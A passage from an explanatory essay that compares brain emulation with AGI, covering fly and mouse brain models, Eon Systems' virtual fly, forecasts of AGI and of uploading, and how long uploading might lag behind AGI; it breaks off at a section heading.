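where n_ij is the number of synapses from i to j, and s_i is +1 if neuron i excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took s_i from another group's predictions of which chemical messenger each neuron uses. W is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number they had to fit. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

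They then used the model to make predictions about real flies. They stimulated taste neurons in the model to see which other cells responded, and silenced cells to see which ones feeding depended on. They did the same with the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Experiments on living flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. The grooming results are more impressive because the team had fitted W using only the feeding circuit.

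This is the best evidence so far that researchers can work out what a brain does from its connectome. But the evidence covers only two well-studied circuits, and every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated. A living brain is always active, and hunger or recent experience can change how a fly responds to the same drop of sugar. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their natural resting rates.

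Lappalainen and colleagues (also 2024) filled in missing values another way. They modelled the fly's visual system from maps of small parts of it, and set the unknown values by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The model's cells came to respond most strongly to the same directions of movement as the matching cells in real flies. The team repeated one wiring pattern across the whole field of view, so the model represents a typical visual system rather than any particular fly's.

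### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, then walks on and eats. A model of a brain flickers beside it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, went further and claimed on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

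Eon Systems described the system a few days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is essentially the model by Shiu, who is on Eon's team. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints, based on X-ray scans of a real fly. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model and lets the activity spread for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One sets the forward speed, two control steering, and others trigger grooming or feeding. The program passes these commands to the body, simulates the next 15 milliseconds of movement, and starts again.

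So the connectome helps determine when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly move its legs. These controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon also added Lappalainen's visual model, but its activity makes little difference to what the fly does, and the company calls it "somewhat decorative" in its post.

The post also acknowledges that Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body and uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a real fly's brain. The model mostly lacks learning, hormones and hunger. The post describes the work as an integration of published components and cautions against taking it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

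Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "upload". *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that the body hides the failings of the brain model. The body's controllers can already produce walking and grooming, so they can turn almost any signal into fly-like behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible action at each moment. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk might produce much the same video.

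Part of this criticism would apply to a real fly. Its brain sends commands to a nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which works out how to move each leg. Leaving the legs to other software is therefore a reasonable shortcut in a model of the brain. The video's main weakness is that it cannot show whether the brain model is any good. Eon could have compared it with the same demonstration run with the connections shuffled, or with the simple script, but its post reports no such comparison. Shiu's original experiments are better evidence because they silenced the same neurons in the model and in living flies.

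Andregg answered his critics by saying that uploading comes in levels. On a loose enough scale, Eon's fly would count as an upload, but so would Shiu's model before it had a body and many other models that use anatomical data. The word "upload" would then no longer distinguish a copy of an individual from a model of a species.

### What a fly would have to do to count

The Carboncopies Foundation wants critics to examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. A living fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. An emulation should have the same moving patch, and its activity should also match the living brain's when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Zanichelli and colleagues also call for tests that combine brain activity, behaviour in a body and responses to interference with particular neurons.

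A model could pass all of those tests and still be generic. Researchers could also use flies to test whether a model reproduces an individual, because even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Suppose researchers took a fly that usually turned left, taught it to avoid a certain smell, and then scanned its brain. An upload of that fly should usually turn left and avoid the smell. An upload of an untrained fly that usually turned right should do neither. If the two uploads behaved alike, the scans would have captured only what flies have in common.

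Eon's fly has not been tested this way. Its wiring comes mostly from one animal, but the post does not compare the virtual fly's habits or memories with that animal's.

### The mouse

Researchers have mapped only pieces of the mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one animal's visual cortex, over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each, and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The block contains around 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of just over 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres, so most of the wiring was still unchecked.

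Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex to predict how individual neurons respond to videos the mouse has not seen. The network's core, trained on several mice, also worked for new mice after the team retrained only the parts that handle input and output. The network is useful for designing experiments, but its internal connections are not the mouse's, so it is a simulation by the definitions in the 2025 report.

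Billeh and colleagues (2020) at the Allen Institute started from anatomy. They modelled about 230,000 neurons of visual cortex, roughly 52,000 of them in detail, and adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings. The model reproduced several features of how real cells respond to moving stripes. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues found that it got the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex wrong. They had to change its connections, which showed that the original model had matched the cells' firing without having the right mechanism.

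Researchers are working on larger maps. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a $150 million programme that includes two efforts to map about 10 cubic millimetres each, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have affected one of them in early 2025, though the technical work appeared to be continuing. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. It would have to estimate most of the wiring unless somebody maps mouse brains far faster than these projects intend to.

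### Large models with estimated wiring

The Blue Brain Project spent years estimating wiring in this way to build detailed models of the rodent cortex at a time when no large connectomes existed. The team placed computer-generated neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number of synapses looked right. A recent version covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and its activity resembles recordings from living animals on a scale of milliseconds. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the project because its wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense, meaning that the model does not reproduce the cortex of any individual rat.

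Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) write in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* that the European Human Brain Project aimed to create a digital infrastructure for neuroscience. They credit it with simulation tools and mention The Virtual Brain, a collection of software and brain data that was in a large clinical trial. Researchers have found these tools useful for modelling circuits and networks of brain regions, but they are not an emulated brain.

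Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built the model of 86 billion simple neurons that ran far slower than real time. They based it on scans of the paper's corresponding author, Jianfeng Feng. The scans suggest which regions are connected by fibres, but not the direction in which signals travel. Within those limits, the team assigned individual connections at random. They gave neurons in the cortex about 1,000 inputs each, while real ones may have 10,000, and left out signal delays and learning.

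Feng's team fitted the model by adjusting its synapses until its simulated blood-flow signals followed those in Feng's own brain scans. At rest, the correlation between the two was 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match), but much of that reflects the fitting. For a harder test, one author rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team fitted the model's visual input region to his scans and let the signals spread. The correlation was over 0.98 in the fitted region and averaged 0.53 across the brain. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ones.

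These results show that a model with human numbers of neurons can run and capture some broad patterns of activity. They provide almost no evidence about whether the individual neurons are right. The team fitted the model using a much smaller network of 200 million neurons, and found that larger networks built to the same recipe gave very similar blood-flow signals. Because the signals changed so little when the network grew 430-fold, the test cannot detect whether any particular neuron has the right connections, and an upload's memories would have to be in those connections.

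## Whether AI arrives before uploading

No laboratory has faithfully emulated even a worm, while AI systems already write software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. This does not settle which will come first, because a field can advance quickly and then stall short of its goal. People who expect AI first also argue that AI does not have to copy the brain, that partial knowledge of the brain would help AI before it made an emulation possible, that AI has far more money and people, and that uploading has to wait for slow physical measurements. Each claim has a reasonable objection, and the economist Robin Hanson has long argued that uploading will come first.

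### AI can use any design that works

An emulation has to match the brain's design in every respect that matters, but an AI developer can use any design that works and ignore whatever the brain does for other reasons, such as keeping its own cells alive. Engineers usually take the second approach, as when they built submarines without copying fish.

One objection to expecting AI first is that it could be easy to build and still arrive after uploading if nobody knows what to build. Flight depends on a few principles that engineers could discover and reuse, but intelligence may not reduce to a few principles. Much of what people call intelligence is unspoken knowledge of a particular world, such as how to carry a full cup through a doorway or what not to mention at a funeral. Evolution and experience put that knowledge into the brain, and an emulation would copy it along with the wiring. It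 seemed that AI programmers would have to work it all out and write it down.

Developers have since got round much of this problem by training large networks on text, pictures and video that people have produced. The networks learn a great deal of the knowledge, including things no programmer could have stated, and the developers often can't explain how the trained networks work. Emulation was attractive because it avoided the need to understand intelligence, and training now avoids much of that need too. The objection is still fairly strong for physical skills, which people seldom put into words.

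### How brain research could help AI first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that research towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. Emulation produces no mind until the scan, the cell models and the computer are all ready, but neuromorphic AI borrows only some of the brain's methods, so its designers can work from a partial understanding of the brain. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain stores a memory of something that happened only once, they would have completed a small part of an emulation, but an AI company could build that method into its next model and use ordinary training for everything else.

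Eth compares the technologies each route depends on, and his comparison supports Bostrom. AI built from scratch depends on computer hardware and AI research. Neuromorphic AI and emulation both depend on hardware and neuroscience, but Eth thinks emulation probably also needs probes small enough to record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain. Most progress towards emulation is therefore also progress towards neuromorphic AI, which requires less progress overall.

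The spillover may be smaller than this suggests, because a team could in principle copy a brain's details without learning why they work. In his blog post *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson says that programmers find it hard to learn from other people's tangled code, and he doubts that inspecting emulated brains would come close to doubling the speed of AI research. Eth expects the tiny probes to help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI.

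There is little evidence on whether brain research would speed up AI. Language models reached their present abilities without a connectome and with an architecture unlike the brain's, so AI does not seem to need help from brain research to stay ahead of uploading. That help would matter mainly if current methods of building AI stopped working.

### Money and people

Schons counts only a few hundred researchers worldwide working on brain emulation, whereas a single survey of AI researchers has had thousands of respondents. The difference in spending is even larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that money is for AI, but it is nearly 5,000 times the $150 million that the US National Institutes of Health committed to its brain-mapping programme in 2023.

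Hanson argues that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. In some measured cases, he writes, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a field with 100 times as many people would move about 10 times as fast. If money worked the same way, a field with 5,000 times the funding would move about 70 times as fast. AI would still progress much faster than uploading, but which arrives first also depends on how far each field has left to go.

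The four companies could also fund uploading. Schons estimates that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which they spend in about a month. But they have little commercial reason to fund one. An AI company can sell each new model and use the income to train the next, but a half-finished brain emulation has few obvious buyers.

### Waiting for measurements

Brain researchers can only collect data as fast as their instruments and chemicals allow. Schons reports that electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five living neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second, and that microscopes can now sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 17 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times the current capacity. By these figures, capacity has doubled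 roughly every 2.8 years, and at that pace researchers would need another 55 years to record the whole brain.

That calculation probably exaggerates the wait, because an emulation might not need a recording of every neuron. Researchers hope to infer most of what they need from dead tissue, and the estimated cost of mapping dead tissue has fallen fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping one mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and human correction of the traced neurons another $7 billion to $21 billion. About three years later, Schons estimated the total cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at either price.

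AI development also has physical limits, since companies have to build and power data centres. But AI developers can run useful experiments on the machines they already own, while brain researchers lack instruments for some of the experiments they most need. Because measuring the brain is slow, an upload within the next ten years is very unlikely. This does not prove that AI will come first, since AI could take even longer.

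### Hanson's case for uploads first

Hanson argued mainly from rates of progress. *Researcher returns diminish* estimates that, at past rates, AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield. He expected brain emulations, which he calls ems, within roughly a century. The website for his book *The Age of Em* likewise forecasts that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability. He knew that recent AI demonstrations had impressed people, but he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive.

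This argument projects AI's slow past progress into the future, but AI has since improved much faster. Hanson was right that one striking demonstration proves little, but the evidence now includes repeated measurements, over several years, of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he also compares the brain to an old computer program. A programmer can write an emulator to run it on a new computer without understanding how the program works. If the program is very complicated, this is likely easier than writing a replacement.

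But someone who emulates an old computer usually has an exact copy of the program and a manual for the processor. Brain researchers have neither, and much of the work of uploading is finding substitutes for them. The comparison also leaves out training, in which developers have a computer search for a program that does the job instead of copying an existing one or writing one by hand. Hanson included statistical methods in what he called the usual kind of AI, but he expected them to keep improving slowly.

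Another argument for uploads arriving first is that people know what they would need to build. Hanson lists cheap computers, scans with enough detail, and models of every kind of brain cell. None is good enough yet, but engineers can work towards each, and nobody can write a similar list for AGI.

The list is less complete than it looks. Its last item includes the unsolved problem of working out what a neuron does from a scan. Sandberg doubts that anyone can forecast how long this will take, because researchers won't know what sort of problem it is until they have solved much of it. Schons warns that a new discovery could lengthen the list, for example by showing that a model neuron needs data on hundreds of kinds of molecule.

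Meanwhile, AI developers now have a rough plan, which is to use more computing power and better algorithms. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 14 a year. Nobody knows whether this will lead to AGI, but developers can follow the plan without waiting for a scientific discovery.

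### Hanson's later argument

In a later post, *Why age of em will happen*, Hanson relies much less on uploads coming first. He accepts that computers may already do much of the world's mental work when ems arrive. Old technologies often survive alongside new ones when jobs vary a lot. For example, people still walk although they have cars. Ems would run on the same fast computers as other AI, and he expects them to win back many jobs and keep some of them for a long time.

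He therefore raised his estimate of the chance that the book's account of an em society would be a useful guide to the future, from at least 5% to 80%. Neither figure is a forecast that uploads will arrive before AI. He was still presenting the scenario in Hanson (2026), *The Age of EM*, a talk at a Foresight Institute event.

The later post also questions whether AGI will have an arrival date. Hanson thinks it very unlikely that one team will "invent" AGI through a few key insights. He expects the economy to accumulate many specialised tools over a long time, until computers can do most mental work. If so, people may never agree on the year AGI arrived, and whether it came before uploading will depend on the threshold they choose. AI has so far developed differently in one respect, since a single general-purpose model can now write code, translate and answer medical questions. Companies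 still have to adapt it to each job, so some of Hanson's gradual account still holds.

### What AI systems can do now

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond that point, because it has too few long tasks.

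*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate held, models would go from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, in a little over a year. They would still need supervision, because they would fail half of the tasks of that length.

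Scores on other tests have risen just as quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. These scores are very hard to reconcile with a wait of two to four centuries, although high scores on tests with clear answers do not show that a system could take over a whole job.

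### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasters give different dates for AGI partly because they set different thresholds for it. In late July 2026, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has to meet stricter conditions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) sets a much higher standard, requiring an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, expects it in 2047. Another of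 the institute's 2026 publications, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, uses recent test results to suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compares several forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers checked it. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence from prediction markets, and from models that extend trends in computing power, mostly fall in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

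Those two survey answers are 69 years apart, so a quoted date means little without its definition. Sarma and colleagues add that wording the same question differently can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. Even forecasters who share a definition and the same data often disagree. Still, the survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and forecasts from markets and computing models have also moved earlier. No AGI forecast from any of these methods has reached its predicted date yet, so nobody knows which method to trust.

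### Forecasts of uploading

Far fewer people have tried to predict when the first human emulation will arrive. The most widely quoted median estimate is 2064. The online explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* correctly attributes it to Sandberg, but it comes from his 2014 model, not the 2008 roadmap he wrote with Bostrom. The estimate assumes that emulation will eventually arrive.

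Sandberg's model finds the year in which the last of three requirements falls into place:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

To get T_hardware, the program randomly picks how much detail an emulation needs and a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then finds the year in which that budget would buy a powerful enough machine, using one of many extrapolations of past computing trends. For the other two dates, it assumes that serious scanning research begins within 30 years. Scanning then takes 10 years, give or take 10, and the time for neuroscience varies much more widely. Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. A quarter of the runs that reached emulation did so by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080, with 2.4% before 2040.

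Using an older set of data on computer prices moved the median to 2059 and raised the share of runs in which computers never became good enough from 20% to 51%. Sandberg warns that many of the inputs are his own guesses.

Two of the model's assumptions now look wrong, and correcting them would move the date in opposite directions. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the runs, but a large enough computer may already exist if an emulation needs only a moderate amount of detail. Sandberg also left out the cost of scanning, which would be tens of billions of dollars even by the lowest current estimates. The model is still useful because it suggests that a lack of visible progress is weaker evidence against uploading than it might seem. Neuroscience came last in 35% of the runs, and Sandberg notes that in those cases emulation could arrive suddenly after years of little apparent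 progress.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered four scenarios in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives by 2063. That scenario could still have a probability of 50% or less.

Schons's 2026 forecast is the most recent of these and has the earliest dates. He suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could be built in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, followed by a human one in the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and makes them conditional on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He also says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The human emulation would be generic, so an upload of a particular person would probably come later.

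| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
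| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | Human emulation, in the likeliest scenario | By 2063 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 |

### Where the dates come closest

Most pairs of forecasts in the table put AI first, often by decades. The order is least certain when a late AI forecast is paired with the earliest upload forecast. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median AI forecasts of 2047 and 2050 nearly coincide with Schons's upload forecast of the late 2040s.

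The two forecasts are less evenly matched than they look. Schons's date is for a generic emulation, and he already calls it optimistic. The institute's threshold is also very demanding, since an AI that could do nearly every office job but was only as good as the average lawyer would not meet it, though many people would call it AGI. It would be unfair to use the 2116 date for full automation, which would put uploads far ahead, because that compares the first working upload with the last job that a machine takes over.

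For uploads to come first, AI would probably have to stall. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, bases such a scenario on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies are making gains this decade that they can't repeat, by raising spending on a single model from about a million dollars towards hundreds of billions and by moving to chips specialised for AI. If that does not produce AGI by the early 2030s, he argues, progress will become much slower. Koene infers that AI would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain, and that emulation research is a sensible hedge.

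Koene makes a good case for funding brain research, but a weaker one for expecting uploads first. He hopes to learn how different parts of the brain combine their methods. AI designers could use that knowledge as soon as it appeared, which is the spillover Bostrom described. Uploads would come first only if AI progress stalled and the neuroscience findings failed to restart it.

### Which kind of computer might be conscious first

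Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to count only systems whose capacity to be better or worse off was at least roughly equal to a human's. Respondents assigned percentages, totaling 100%, to the possible kinds of first digital mind.

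The median answers were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation and 10% for some other kind, with 20% for no digital mind ever. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) If we use the average answers instead and leave out "never", brain simulation accounts for a little under a quarter of the total.

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected machine learning to come first mainly because companies are investing so heavily in it, and some mentioned that large brain projects had failed to meet their goals. They expected this even though they thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of consciousness in principle, with a median of 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine learning.

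These answers concern consciousness rather than ability, so they don't directly show whether AGI will precede uploading. Someone could be sure that AGI will arrive in 2032 and uploads in 2080, yet name a brain simulation as the first digital mind because they are sure that machine-learning systems can never be conscious. Conversely, a machine-learning system might become conscious years before any system is capable enough to count as AGI. Respondents gave a median chance of 27.5% that some digital mind would arrive before AGI, which they understood as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks.

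The sample is also small, and Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds. They warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think such minds are likely or important.

### An invented set of odds

Comparing central dates hides how uncertain each forecast is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2035, 35% between 2035 and 2060, and 25% later or never. For the first upload of a particular person, the same forecaster gives 2%, 38% and 60% for the same periods. These numbers are invented, but they roughly fit the forecasts in the table.

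If the two arrivals are independent, the forecaster can multiply the chances to fill in every combination:

| | Upload before 2035 (2%) | Upload 2035 to 2060 (38%) | Upload later or never (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI before 2035 (40%)** | 0.8% | 15.2% | 24% |
| **AGI 2035 to 2060 (35%)** | 0.7% | 13.3% | 21% |
| **AGI later or never (25%)** | 0.5% | 9.5% | 15% |

AGI falls in an earlier period than uploads in 60% of cases and a later one in 11%. In the other 29%, both fall in the same period, so the table can't show which came first. About half of that 29% is in the bottom right cell, which includes futures where neither ever arrives. Nearly all of the 11% comes from one cell, where AGI is late or never comes and an upload arrives between 2035 and 2060.

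The assumption of independence matters most for that cell. A war, an economic collapse or an end to falling computing prices could hold back both technologies, so a world without AGI by 2060 might well be a world without uploads too. If AGI is late, the chance of an upload between 2035 and 2060 might be only 20%, instead of 38%. With the overall odds for uploads unchanged, uploads would then fall in the earlier period in only 6% of cases.

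A delay in AI could also speed up uploading. If AI stalled, some of its researchers and investors might turn to brain research. Governments might also ban AGI development but not emulation. One reason Caviola and Saad's respondents gave for expecting AGI first was that uploading first would require a coordinated moratorium on AGI built with machine learning. If late AGI raised the chance of an upload in the middle period to 55%, uploads would fall in the earlier period in 15% of cases.

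Early AGI might also speed up brain research and make uploading possible sooner. That would shorten the gap between the two, but AGI would still have come first.

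## How long uploading would lag behind AI

AGI would speed up only the parts of brain research that are limited by how much thinking researchers can do. If a company had a system tomorrow that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, thousands of copies working on brain emulation might finish some of the work in days. Other parts involve waiting for cells to grow or a gel to set, which extra intelligence wouldn't speed up.

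### Work that more thinking would shorten

Tracing neurons through microscope images would probably speed up the most, because the slow part is correcting the software's mistakes, which takes judgement that an AI could supply. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that this bottleneck will disappear entirely after AGI, leaving the physical work as the limit.

AI could also design better experiments on the update rules. For each measurement, researchers would grow a neuron of a known type in a dish, stimulate it, fix it at a chosen moment and examine its molecules. The essay's author puts the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement. AI could do little to lower that price, but it could reduce the number of measurements by choosing the most informative ones.

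Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to learn the rules for every type of neuron in the human brain. Researchers worked out the classical learning rules for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, and have fitted detailed models of single chemical pathways to between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements. No one has tried to learn all the rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types. If researchers could study each type separately with about 1,000 measurements, a million would be enough, costing roughly $100 million. If the rules depend heavily on a neuron's circumstances, they might need 100 million measurements, costing $5 billion to $10 billion.

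AI might replace some of these experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. At present a simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, which the essay estimates is 1,000 to 10,000 times the price of a real one. But it would show every molecule at every moment, whereas researchers can fix and examine a real neuron only once. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the cost, and AGI should be good at finding them. Researchers would still need some real neurons to check the results.

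### Work that has to wait

Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature enough for experiments on learning. A laboratory with more incubators would get more neurons, but no sooner. Researchers who learn something from one batch and want to test it on another have to wait again.

Preparing each cubic-millimetre block of brain for expansion microscopy takes four or five days, mostly for the gel to set and the chemicals to soak in. Laboratories could treat many of the 1.2 million blocks at once, but the chemistry would still take at least several weeks by the LessWrong essay's estimate.

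Imaging is more flexible, because extra microscopes make it faster. By the essay's estimate, 16,000 light microscopes could scan an expanded human brain in a year, if manufacturers could give fast microscopes high enough resolution. A three-month scan would take 64,000, and manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The essay describes mass production as a modest industrial task, since the instruments are fairly simple, and predicts that the supply of components would limit production.

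### The case for about a year

The essay's author then lists the steps that have to follow one another after AGI:

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3 to 12 months | Two to four batches of neurons, each of which has to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour, once or twice |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue, imaging it and reconstructing the wiring |

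These times add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author's very optimistic figure is about six months, which assumes that the steps overlap slightly, simulations replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time, and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. The author thinks more than 12 months is more realistic, and refers to several years in the essay's summary.

This estimate measures the lag from the arrival of AGI, but it relies on superintelligent AI to remove every delay that isn't physical. If superintelligence came three years after AGI, most of those three years would have to be added to the lag.

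The schedule for the microscopes is also tight. At the essay's rates, scanning a human brain in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. To have them ready in time, somebody would have to order them while the experiments on update rules were still running, before anyone knew which molecules the scan had to record. If the mouse tests then showed that the scan needed several more rounds of staining, the imaging would take several times as long or need several times as many microscopes.

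Testing could take longer still. The essay compares an emulation with slightly wrong update rules to a person on a long-term drug, recognisably the same but with altered moods and learning. Such changes might not show in the first week. To find out whether an emulated mouse learns normally over six months, researchers need six months of behaviour from living mice to compare it with. A cautious team might also want to succeed with monkeys before scanning a person, because the scan would destroy the brain and could not be repeated if it failed.

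Six months is therefore best treated as a lower limit. A lag of a year or two seems possible if superintelligence follows AGI quickly and people are willing to spend heavily before they know the method works. With more caution or less money, a lag of several years is more likely.

The lag also depends on when AGI arrives. The essay's author estimates that all the emulation research done before AGI would shorten the lag by only half a month if AGI came in three years, and by only three months if it came in twenty. The second figure looks too low. On Schons's optimistic dates, laboratories twenty years from now, in the mid-2040s, would have a mouse emulation and be close to a generic human one, so AGI would have much less left to do.

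### Why the gains may not multiply

Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. He is explaining why recent progress in AI has not made his predicted dates earlier, so he does not say how long the work would take after AGI. His reasons would still apply then, because when steps follow one another, making one instant saves only the time that step took.

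A longer chain of steps also makes it more likely that something will go wrong. If the work has 30 steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Raising each step to 99% would bring the overall chance to about 74%, and careful planning by AI might achieve that for the engineering. But planning couldn't prevent surprises in the biology, such as a molecule that nobody knew was important, and each surprise could require another round of experiments.

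Schons adds that much of the necessary skill is tacit, learned over years in the laboratory and seldom written down. AGI could acquire it only by controlling robots or by working through people, no faster than those people could work by hand. He also lists the cost of specialised equipment and ethical limits on using human brain tissue, neither of which more intelligence would directly remove.

### A forty-year programme with AI's help

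An invented example shows how the two kinds of work combine. Suppose that without AGI the rest of the work would take people 40 years, made up of 12 years of physical work and 28 years of everything else, one after the other. If AGI makes the physical work 3 times as fast and the rest 100 times as fast, the total is

T = 12/3 + 28/100 = 4 + 0.28 ≈ 4.3 years

The 28 years shrink to a little over three months, and physical work takes up nearly all of the time that remains. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

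| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 years |
| Other work 1,000 times as fast, not 100 | 4.0 years |
| Other work only 10 times as fast | 6.8 years |
| Physical work 6 times as fast, not 3 | 2.3 years |
| Physical work no faster at all | 12.3 years |
| 20 of the 40 years are physical, not 12 | 6.9 years |

Making the AI think another ten times faster would shorten the lag by only three months, while doubling the speed of the physical work would shorten it by two years. The lag depends mostly on the years of physical work required, divided by how much AGI speeds that work up.

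AGI would have to make the 12 years of physical work more than 12 times as fast to bring the total down to about a year. That might be possible if imaging took up most of those years, because extra microscopes would shorten it. It would be very difficult if researchers spent most of them waiting for neurons to mature and animals to learn. People who agree completely about AI could still expect different lags because they disagree about how much the physical work can be sped up.

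### Estimates of a decade or more

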